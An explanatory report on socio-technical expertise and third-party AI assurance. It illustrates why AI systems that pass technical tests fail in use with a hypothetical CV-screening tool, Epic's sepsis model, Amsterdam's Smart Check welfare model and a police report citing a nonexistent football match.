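# Socio-technical expertise in organisations that deploy AI, and the market for third-party AI assurance

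## What are socio-technical expertise and AI assurance?

Socio-technical expertise is the ability to analyse a technology and the people, work, rules and institutions around it as one system. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the way an organisation manages it, deserves trust. An organisation that deploys AI generally needs socio-technical expertise among its own staff and can buy much of the assurance from outside firms.

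A hypothetical warehouse company in Leeds gets 20,000 applications a year for supervisor jobs and employs six recruiters. It buys a tool that scores every CV from 0 to 100, and tells the recruiters to open only those above a cut-off. The company that built the tool is the *developer*. The warehouse company is the *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. (A company that uses a tool it built is both.) Before signing, the warehouse company asks for evidence that the tool treats women fairly, and the developer pays an outside *assurance firm* to test it. The applicants are the people affected, but they have no say in these decisions.

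*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties more finely, into leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. This helps because it separates the manager who buys the tool from the recruiter who has to work with it. The word "provider" can be confusing because British officials use it for assurance firms, while in EU law it means roughly the developer.

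### What "socio-technical" means

Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, define the socio-technical perspective as viewing society and technology "together as one coherent system". They contrast this with the truism that technology affects society, which treats the two as separate. Someone who holds the truism will ask what effect the CV tool has on hiring. In Chen and Metcalf's view, hiring outcomes depend on the tool's score together with the cut-off somebody picked, the number of recruiters, how they handle borderline candidates, and who applies. A change in any of these can change who gets hired, even if the software stays the same.

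Technical analysis keeps its place in this picture. Does the code work, does it run reliably in the laboratory, does it meet the customer's specification? Chen and Metcalf add three further questions, and all of them bite in the Leeds case:

- What systems surround the technology? Six recruiters with 20,000 CVs will lean on the score far more heavily than sixty would.
- What problem can it actually solve? If new supervisors leave because of the night shifts, a better ranking of CVs won't keep them.
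- What inequalities of power are at play? A rejected applicant cannot see the score, let alone contest it.

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) reported the first mining study by the Tavistock Institute, a British centre for research on working life. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that Bamforth, a former miner, had gone back to his old colliery. There he found small groups of men who swapped roles and largely supervised themselves, with high output and little absenteeism, while the conventional parts of the same pit did badly. Trist concluded that both output and job satisfaction depend on the fit between the equipment and the way people organise their work around it.

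Many people now use the word "socio-technical" much more loosely. Chen and Metcalf found official documents that don't define it, and they suspect that some technologists use it to dismiss whatever they consider somebody else's job. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary findings from an ongoing review of the research literature, which started from a search that returned 1,525 articles. One finding is that the term is sometimes used purely instrumentally: a team adds a checklist of social considerations to a finished product, or borrows the word to make the product look legitimate. So the warehouse company learns very little from a brochure that calls the CV tool "socio-technically designed" until somebody asks which recruiters the developer watched at work, and for how long.

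### Whose knowledge counts

In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, the companion brief from Data & Society, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue that technical assessment is not enough, because a system can perform as its engineers intended and still fail in practice. They want governments to hire from the humanities and social sciences, and to advertise some posts that require no engineering. The fields they have in mind include anthropology, sociology and user-experience research, and the methods range from surveys and focus groups to ethnography (close observation of people in their own setting) and participatory research, in which the people concerned help to design the study. Their best example predates AI. Researchers worked with community organisations to run large audits of the American housing market, which exposed discrimination against Black buyers and tenants.

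The institute is partly arguing for its own field, since its researchers mostly come from the social study of science and technology. The argument is still sound, but a list of academic disciplines leaves out much of what the warehouse company needs to know. A recruiter may know that good supervisors who came up through temping agencies write four-line CVs. An employment lawyer knows which questions the company may not ask, and a union representative hears from people who never got an interview.

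The coal studies support this wider reading. Trist recalled that the area's general manager devised the technical scheme for the new seam, but that the miners proposed how to staff it. Chen and Metcalf give a similar example, Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning tool at Duke University Hospital for spotting a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had modelled the diagnostic skill of physicians, but nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work with the tool. A trained ethnographer, or anyone who asked a nurse, would probably have discovered this in advance.

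### Assurance and the checks within it

The term "assurance" comes from accounting. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides it into measuring how a system functions, evaluating its risks and results against a benchmark, and communicating the findings to people who need them. The same guide lists four things that an assurance firm might examine. In the Leeds case, these are the old CVs on which the developer trained the tool, the model that produces the scores, the finished product with its screens and settings, and the warehouse company's hiring process, in which the tool is used. The *scope* of an engagement is the set of systems, uses, risks and dates that it covers, so two honest reports on the same tool can have almost nothing in common if their scopes differ.

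Four more terms need separating, because salespeople run them together.

An *evaluation* is a test or study of what a system does, with or without a pass mark. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, a proposal for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models, uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it. For the CV tool, the assurance firm might submit 500 CVs twice, once as a designed PDF and once as plain text, and report how much the scores differ without setting a pass mark.

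An *audit* is a check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Under *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the auditor must have the requirements before starting. Suppose the contract in Leeds requires that no group's pass rate fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. The firm runs the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women through the tool with the cut-off at 50, and 600 men and 540 women pass. The women's pass rate is 0.90 of the men's (540/600), so the tool meets the requirement. A statistical comparison like this across demographic groups is called a *bias audit*, and New York City requires one for some hiring tools.

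*Certification* is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. ISO/IEC call a company's statement about itself a "declaration" instead. The developer might obtain a certificate that its management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The tool could still score CVs badly, because the certificate covers how the developer runs its business. ISO/IEC also warn that a statement of conformity does not by itself carry a legal guarantee.

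*Accreditation* is formal recognition that a body is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify others. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this. It would examine the firm that certified the developer, but not the CV tool.

The boundary between assurance and audit is less settled. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for a check on outcomes, done mostly after deployment and mostly to find fault. They use "assurance" for work that also covers how people built and introduced the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it. ISO/IEC's vocabulary conflicts with this distinction because it says processes and management systems can be audited too, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this work. Both they and the UK government treat audits as one part of assurance.

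### First, second and third parties

The checker's independence matters as much as the method, but sources define the terms for it inconsistently. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the thing being examined, a second-party check from someone with an interest in using it, and a third-party check from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. *Outsider Oversight (2022)*, a paper on audit policy in the United States, follows a similar convention but bases it on who hired the checker. *Addressing the regulatory gap (2024)*, on European law, is stricter and treats anyone with a contract with the developer as a second party at best. The three schemes apply to the CV tool as follows.

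| Who checks the tool | ISO/IEC | *Outsider Oversight* | *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | First party | First party | First party |
| The warehouse company's analysts | Second party | Second party | No clear place |
| A firm that the warehouse company hires | Second party if the company controls the work, otherwise third | Second party | Third party |
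| A firm that the developer hires | Third party, unless the developer controls the work | Third party, if independent | Second party |
| Academics or journalists with no contract | Third party, if they check against stated requirements | Third-party oversight, but not conventionally an audit | Third party |

Kim and colleagues use "third party" even more loosely, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include an employee from another department.

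The most useful test is probably the one in ISO/IEC's notes, which is based on control. For a deployer's purposes, third-party assurance comes from an organisation that neither built nor uses the system and is independent of those that do. A fee from the developer strains that independence but does not automatically end it. The warehouse company therefore learns little from the words "third-party audit" on a report's cover. It also needs to know who paid for the audit, who set its scope and who could change its conclusions.

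### Why each needs the other

Suppose the audit in Leeds was competent and independent, and found that women passed at 0.90 times the rate of men at a cut-off of 50. The warehouse company still has too many CVs to read, so a manager raises the cut-off until only one man in ten passes. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same small gap in scores means that about 100 of every 1,000 men and 76 of every 1,000 women now pass, compared with 600 and 540 before. The ratio drops to 0.76, below the contract's four-fifths threshold. The software is the same and the audit report is still accurate, but it covers a cut-off that the company no longer uses.

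Somebody at the deployer has to notice this. They need to know enough statistics to see that a cut-off matters, and enough about the recruiting office to find out that a manager moved it. They should also ask whether the CVs in the test came from warehouse supervisors or office staff, and whether the developer has updated the model since.

To a degree, the company could buy more assurance instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a reasonable case that shared independent audits spare less expert organisations the cost of examining a model themselves, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) recommends outside firms to companies that lack the capability in-house. This works for general questions about a model, because the answers are much the same for every buyer. But judging whether the test conditions match those in Leeds requires knowledge of conditions in Leeds,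 and even *Frontier AI Auditing*, which focuses on developers, calls for separate deployment-level assessments.

Assurance also depends on socio-technical expertise. In 2024 the UK government observed that most bias audits measured purely technical or statistical notions of fairness. Its example shows why that is not enough. An outside auditor finds that a recruitment tool favours candidates who live in a certain area. The statistics show only a pattern in addresses, and someone has to know that addresses there may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability to recognise a fairness problem.

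An assurance firm without that kind of knowledge can also measure the wrong thing. The Leeds recruiters, for example, might be short of time, ignore the cut-off, sort the list by score and stop reading after the first thirty names. Measuring the pass rate at 50, or at any other cut-off, would then miss what matters, which is who appears in the top thirty. The firm could discover this by spending a morning in the recruiting office, but not by analysing the scores. Research for the UK government's roadmap found that AI auditors must be able to judge wider societal impacts as well as technical compliance, though British assurance firms report trouble finding people with the full range of skills.

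Kim and colleagues include the morning in the office in their method, which has a set of interview questions for each group of stakeholders. They tried the method on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They describe the evidence as early, and they ran both trials themselves. The interviews also work only if the deployer has people who can answer the questions. Someone in Leeds has to know what the recruiters do with the list and be willing to tell an outsider.

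## Why do AI systems that pass technical tests fail in use?

A technical test measures how often a system gives the right output for a chosen set of inputs. The result holds for the people whose data went into the test, the settings the testers picked, and their definition of a right output. A deployer usually changes at least one of these, often without noticing, as the manager in Leeds did by raising the cut-off. Some of the resulting failures are ordinary engineering faults that a better model would fix, but others would remain however much the software improved.

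### The same alert in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals buy the same alert for a dangerous condition. Its *sensitivity* is 80%, meaning it goes off for 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition. Its *specificity* is 90%, meaning it stays off for 90 of every 100 who don't. The condition affects 7% of patients at one hospital, which treats a lot of very sick people, and 2% at the other.

| For every 1,000 patients | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
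|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 56 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 93 | 98 |
| All alerts | 149 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 56/149 = 38% | 16/114 = 14% |

With the same software and the same test results, a nurse who answers an alert finds a sick patient more than one time in three where the condition is common, but only one time in seven where it is rare.

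A statistician who knows the local rate can work this out, but only someone who knows the ward is likely to notice the problems that follow. Perhaps most of the 16 correct alerts concern patients whom a doctor put on antibiotics two hours earlier, so they are correct but useless. The false ones may cluster on people just back from surgery, whose pulse is high anyway. The alert appears to whoever has the patient's record open, which at three in the morning is an agency nurse with eleven other patients. By the second week, staff close it before reading it, though its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged.

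### Five mechanisms and five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace such failures to abstraction, the habit of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and leaving out whatever surrounds it. Computer science students pick up this habit on their first day. The paper is about fairness, which it argues is a property of a whole court or employer rather than of a piece of software, and it names five "traps" that catch designers who look for fairness in the software. The argument applies fairly well to accuracy and usefulness too. But the traps are designers' mistakes, and a deployer meets only the consequences, so they don't neatly match what goes wrong on a ward or in a recruiting office.

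The simplest reason these systems fail is that they are used on a different population from the one they were tested on. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes an algorithm that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It caught 87% of cases in validation but only 60 to 80% in public clinics in northern India. Its specificity there fell as low as 14%, which means that at worst it flagged 86 of every 100 people without the disease. Part of the reason was that routine screening there uses a camera that works without widening the pupil, and its pictures are poorer than those in the validation set.

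Selbst and colleagues use the term *Portability Trap* for the mistake designers make when they reuse a system built for one social setting in another. They give the example of French electrical equipment that failed in West Africa because its engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for the power. Statistical methods can adapt a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues think these methods are too crude because they treat a new social setting as a change in the data.

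A model can also be good at predicting the wrong thing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. They found that it used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm missed many Black patients, though it would have passed a test of how well it predicted spending.

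The related trap is *Formalism*, the belief that a formula can capture a social idea such as fairness. The four-fifths threshold in the Leeds contract is an example. American employment law has a similar 80% rule, but, as Selbst and colleagues point out, it only opens an inquiry. The employer must then show that its test relates to the job, and the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective, less discriminatory test. A contract that includes only the threshold is easy to audit, but a developer can satisfy it with a tool that a court would reject.

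New software also changes the work around it. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians, already at odds, fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results. Values can shift too. A judge who sees a score for the risk of reoffending may come to weigh that risk above rehabilitation, partly because only the risk has a number. Failing to foresee such effects is called the *Ripple Effect Trap*. In sepsis care, the open questions are more practical, such as whether an alert should go to a nurse or a doctor and what score should call for an urgent response. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that researchers deal with these questions inconsistently.

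AI systems can also fail because of how people use their output. Many American courts show judges a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant, and judges follow it inconsistently. Imagine a tool that recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows it for one group, but detains 15 of the 60 in the other. The release rates are now 60% and 45%, so the developer's guarantee of equal treatment holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions. Designers who leave the judge out of the system they analyse fall into what Selbst and colleagues call the *Framing Trap*.

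Hospital staff often ignore an AI system's output altogether. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, which Mirugwe attributes as much to workload as to the model. The form of the alert also matters. The most common form in practice is a pop-up that staff must dismiss before they can continue, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (2026), and it tires people quickly if the threshold is too low. Staff probably learn both neglect and over-trust from a tool's track record, so they stop reading alerts that are wrong six times out of seven and stop checking a tool after months of correct results.

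Finally, people may adapt to a system that judges them, as they do with credit scores, which also falls under the Ripple Effect Trap. One questionnaire behind COMPAS, an American tool for scoring defendants, asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested. A defendant who sees the point of the question is likely to give a low number. Selbst and colleagues consider this problem likely but have not measured it. In Leeds, applicants who learn that software scores their CVs will start writing for the software, but the audit used CVs from before they knew.

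The remaining trap, the *Solutionism Trap*, is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. It matches none of these mechanisms, because a system can work exactly as planned and still be a poor idea. The warehouse company is already in this trap if its new supervisors are leaving because of the night shifts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, or 7%.

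The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. Of those alerts, 843 (about 12%) were correct, and only 183 concerned patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor would therefore have had to investigate about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

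Epic responded partly by recommending a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses to reduce false alarms, according to a company statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The higher threshold would also have missed more cases. The deeper disagreement was over how to define sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, granted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to mean much to a hospital or its patients.

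Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a subtler problem in 77,582 hospitalisations at the same university. They calculated the AUC three times:

- 0.87, using every score up to the patient's discharge
- 0.62, using only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis
- 0.47, using only scores from before staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment

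Before anyone on the ward had acted, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data encoded the clinicians' own suspicion, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If she was right, the model was partly returning that suspicion to them as a score. Any model would also lose some accuracy this early, because it has less data to use. Epic replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had reported that the same model benefited patients.

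(Mirugwe gives the 0.87 as the share of high-risk patients identified, but an AUC is not a share of patients. With all the data the model caught 79% of cases, and before any test or treatment it caught 20%.)

Even the formal definition of sepsis may be a poor target for a model to predict. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers train on. A model that warned of this onset four hours ahead would still alert clinicians three hours after they would, on average, have started treatment.

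In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found that the new one did better at all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, against 7 to 14% of the old version's. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

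The variation between hospitals matters more to a hospital than the average. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copies another's setting could miss many more cases than it expects. Real hospitals also differ in more than the base rate, which was all that varied in the two-hospital example. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan (5.9%) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (2.2%), yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were right, 13% against 20%. Specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients and when it begins later in a hospital stay.

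Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. The Michigan study excluded 30% of encounters with sepsis because the patient met the criteria within that hour and the blood count had not come back. How fast it comes back depends on the laboratory and on how busy the ward is, so the 30% would mean little to anybody who hadn't worked there.

Workflow can make a good model fail in other ways. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when every score was judged separately, which is closer to how clinicians see them. Many hospitals also mute the alert for a while after it goes off, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and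 colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppresses the later, correct one. The locally tuned models in the four-system study did better score by score (0.75 to 0.85, looking twelve hours ahead), so tuning may recover part of the loss, although the decision to mute is separate from the model.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, a task caseworkers had been doing by hand. An investigator can demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, target them better and avoid bias. It later gave several versions of the model to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with *MIT Technology Review*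 and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project.

The city's data scientists took more care than most. They chose a model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

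The first version of Amsterdam's model was biased, but which group it was biased against depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. Both results are possible because it flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can equalise every such measure. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that this spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly.

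To reduce the gap between nationalities, the team reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants whose files had been in order. The gap nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

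The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, though the city had planned to start in March. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who should be flagged. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that parents fared worse too, which the city had never checked. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the data the city gave the journalists.

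One group had wanted to stop much earlier. The Participation Council, 15 people who include benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments persuaded the city to drop several variables, age among them. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment, which in its view affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it wrote, so running an algorithm over all of them was "disproportionate". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was too much emotion in the group. That seems unfair, since the council had made a version of the base-rate argument more than a year before the pilot bore it out. (Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so the 3% somewhat overstates the case.)

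The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers' decisions, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### A football match that never took place

In November 2025 the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv played at Villa Park in Birmingham without its supporters, whom the authorities had banned. The police report used to justify the ban cited a match that had never taken place. The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for 'gross misconduct'* (2026) describes this as an alleged AI hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one. *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) reports that the chief constable stepped down after a critical report on the force's handling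 of the match. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member over the ban. The nonexistent match is only one of the issues, and the investigation has not established who was at fault.

If the allegation is right, the chatbot invented a past fixture, which is a well-known kind of technical failure. The error would have done little harm in an answer to a curious fan, but in a police report it became part of a case for excluding people from a stadium. Looking at a fixture list would have exposed it in a minute, yet no check caught it before the report was used.

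Test conditions for language models can also differ from conditions of use. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, developers build filters to block disallowed answers, while users hold long conversations that weaken the model's safety training. This is a weaker objection to testing than the essay suggests, because testers can hold long conversations too, once they know that users do.

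### Would better models and better tests have been enough?

An engineer could attribute these failures to incomplete engineering work. Epic's first model was weak, Amsterdam's had a badly chosen threshold, and a language model produced false information. On this view, better models and proper testing would solve the problem.

When the four health systems switched to version 2 of Epic's model, they changed nothing else in the clinical workflow, and the share of correct alerts roughly doubled. This is about as clear a test of a better model as a working hospital can offer. Mirugwe therefore goes too far in concluding that the gap between accuracy and benefit is not an engineering problem that a better model could solve.

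Still, about three in four alerts were wrong even at the best site, and improving the model won't make the blood count arrive sooner. Wong, Currey and colleagues also did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died. A trial at several hospitals did find lower mortality with TREWS, a rival system developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to the clinicians' involvement, but concedes that the two systems also differ in their data, target and institutional support. The comparison therefore can't show how much the involvement contributed.

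The case for better testing depends on the kind of testing. A trial on the hospital's own patients, with its own alert settings, might well have revealed the effect of muting, but a larger benchmark would not have. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend local validation to every hospital that installs the model. But somebody has to know that staff mute the alerts before anyone can test what muting does. This makes better testing one of the jobs of socio-technical staff, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

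When a model is tested after installation, its alerts can make it look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the 2026 study used those same orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed, which is reassuring but doesn't rule it out.

In the police case, a better model would have been less likely to invent a match, but it might also have made officers less likely to check. An error that occurs once in a thousand reports is harder to guard against than one that occurs weekly. A rule that someone must look up every factual claim before the report is sent out would work with a good or bad model, provided people follow it.

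Amsterdam is the hardest case for the engineer. The excess investigations came from a foreseeable technical fault. The team trained the model on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, then used it on a population in which far fewer did. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it because there were so few applications. De Koning wanted another twelve months of testing and refinement, which might have fixed both problems.

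It would not have satisfied the Participation Council, which objected to the experiment itself. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Chen and Metcalf's *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* argues for prohibiting AI in decisions about public benefits, however accurate it is. Amsterdam's experience doesn't support going that far, because Smart Check only chose whom to investigate and the caseworkers were biased too. The pilot was a good test, since it exposed the faults within months and the city acted on them. But even if Smart Check had passed, the city would still have had to decide whether to run every applicant through a fraud model.

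## What do socio-technical staff do inside a deploying organisation?

Every deployer has to make Amsterdam's decision, whether it wants the system at all, and then a string of smaller ones. Suppose the warehouse company in Leeds gives this work to an AI lead, a compliance officer who used to be a recruiter. She can't do it all herself, and much of her job is getting other people to do their part. The steps overlap in practice, but a sensible order for the CV tool would be:

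| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the job needs AI | AI lead, head of recruitment, a warehouse manager | A short statement of the problem and the alternatives |
| Map who is affected | AI lead, recruiters, union representative, some past applicants | A list of groups, possible harms and early signs of each |
| Question the developer | Buyer, lawyer, data analyst | Written answers and contract terms |
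| Test in the real workflow | Data analyst, recruiters | Results for the company's own applicants and settings |
| Design human oversight | Head of recruitment, recruiters | Instructions, time and the power to overrule scores |
| Set up complaints and monitoring | Personnel department, data analyst | A route for applicants and a monthly sheet of figures |
| Decide when to stop | A named director, advised by the AI lead | Stopping rules and a fallback, agreed before launch |

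### Before signing

The head of recruitment wants the tool because there are too many CVs to read. The AI lead first calculates that reading 20,000 CVs a year, at five minutes each, takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The company could hire a seventh recruiter instead, so it should compare that salary with the price of the tool plus the cost of looking after it. An even cheaper option is to say in the advertisement that the job involves nights and ask applicants to confirm that they can work them. If a third of applicants then dropped out, there would be a third less reading, and fewer new supervisors might leave later.

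She writes this up in a page or two and adds the result that would justify buying the tool. "Faster screening" is a poor choice, because any cut-off speeds up screening, however bad the scores are. The share of new supervisors still in the job after a year is better, though it takes a year to measure.

The lead next maps the groups who are affected, because "applicants" is too broad a category to be useful. The recruiters point out people who came up through temping agencies and write very short CVs. The union representative adds people who took years out to look after a parent, and a past applicant mentions that she wrote her CV on a phone. For each group, the lead notes what could go wrong and how the company would find out. She does this before the company signs anything, because a new requirement costs much less to add to a draft contract than to a finished one.

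Boston Consulting Group (BCG) follows a similar order on a larger scale. It is one of seven companies profiled in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. BCG outlines a project's risks before work starts and does a full impact assessment once the project goes ahead. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection, law and compliance record risks and safeguards in a shared tool. BCG can class a use as high-risk even where the law does not, for example if it may involve children. A council of senior executives reviews every high-risk case. BCG supplied this account itself, and the people its systems affect have no part in the process described.

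The developer's answers matter most where they would change what the company does. In Leeds the lead might ask:

- Whose CVs did you train and test the tool on, and how many belonged to warehouse supervisors?
- At which cut-offs did the assurance firm test it?
- How often do you update the model, and will you warn us first?
- Can we export every score, including those of people we rejected?
- If an applicant asks why the tool gave a low score, what can we tell them?

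A sales representative can easily say yes to most of these questions, so the lawyer writes the answers into the contract. A clause requiring 30 days' notice of any update gives the analyst time to rerun her tests. The developer may refuse, and a company with six recruiters has little bargaining power. If it does, the lead knows which risks the company would have to monitor itself, or has a reason to buy another product.

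### Between signing and launch

The safest way to test the tool is to let it score CVs while nobody in recruitment can see the scores. Say the company does this for a month and receives 1,600 CVs. The recruiters read them all as usual and pick 80 people to interview. The analyst then compares their choices with the scores and finds that 1,100 CVs fell below the cut-off, including those of 20 of the 80 chosen applicants. If the company had rejected everyone below the cut-off, it would have lost a quarter of the people its recruiters wanted to meet. If 14 of those 20 had come through temping agencies, the recruiters' warning was right.

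The recruiters might be wrong about those 20. The company can find out by interviewing all 80 without telling the interviewers the scores. If low scorers get job offers about as often as high scorers, the cut-off is excluding good candidates. With so few candidates, a month of this can reveal only a large problem.

A silent test also can't show how recruiters behave once they see the scores. To find out, the lead could sit with three of the six recruiters while they use the tool for a few weeks. She might discover that they sort the list and stop at the thirtieth name, or that they open a CV scored 91 already expecting to like it.

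Human oversight is often only a sentence in a policy saying that a person makes the final decision. It is meaningful only if that person has the time, information and permission to disagree. In Leeds, the recruiters could read a random 5% of the CVs below the cut-off, which is 55 a month and would take about four and a half hours away from other work. If 20 good candidates are among the 1,100, a sample of 55 will contain one of them on average, and in about 36% of months it will contain none. The company therefore has to pool several months' samples before concluding that the cut-off is safe.

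Recruiters also need to be able to invite a low-scoring candidate without asking a manager first, and the lead counts how often they do. If no recruiter has done so after six months, the tool may be excellent, but it is more likely that recruiters aren't checking its scores.

### After launch

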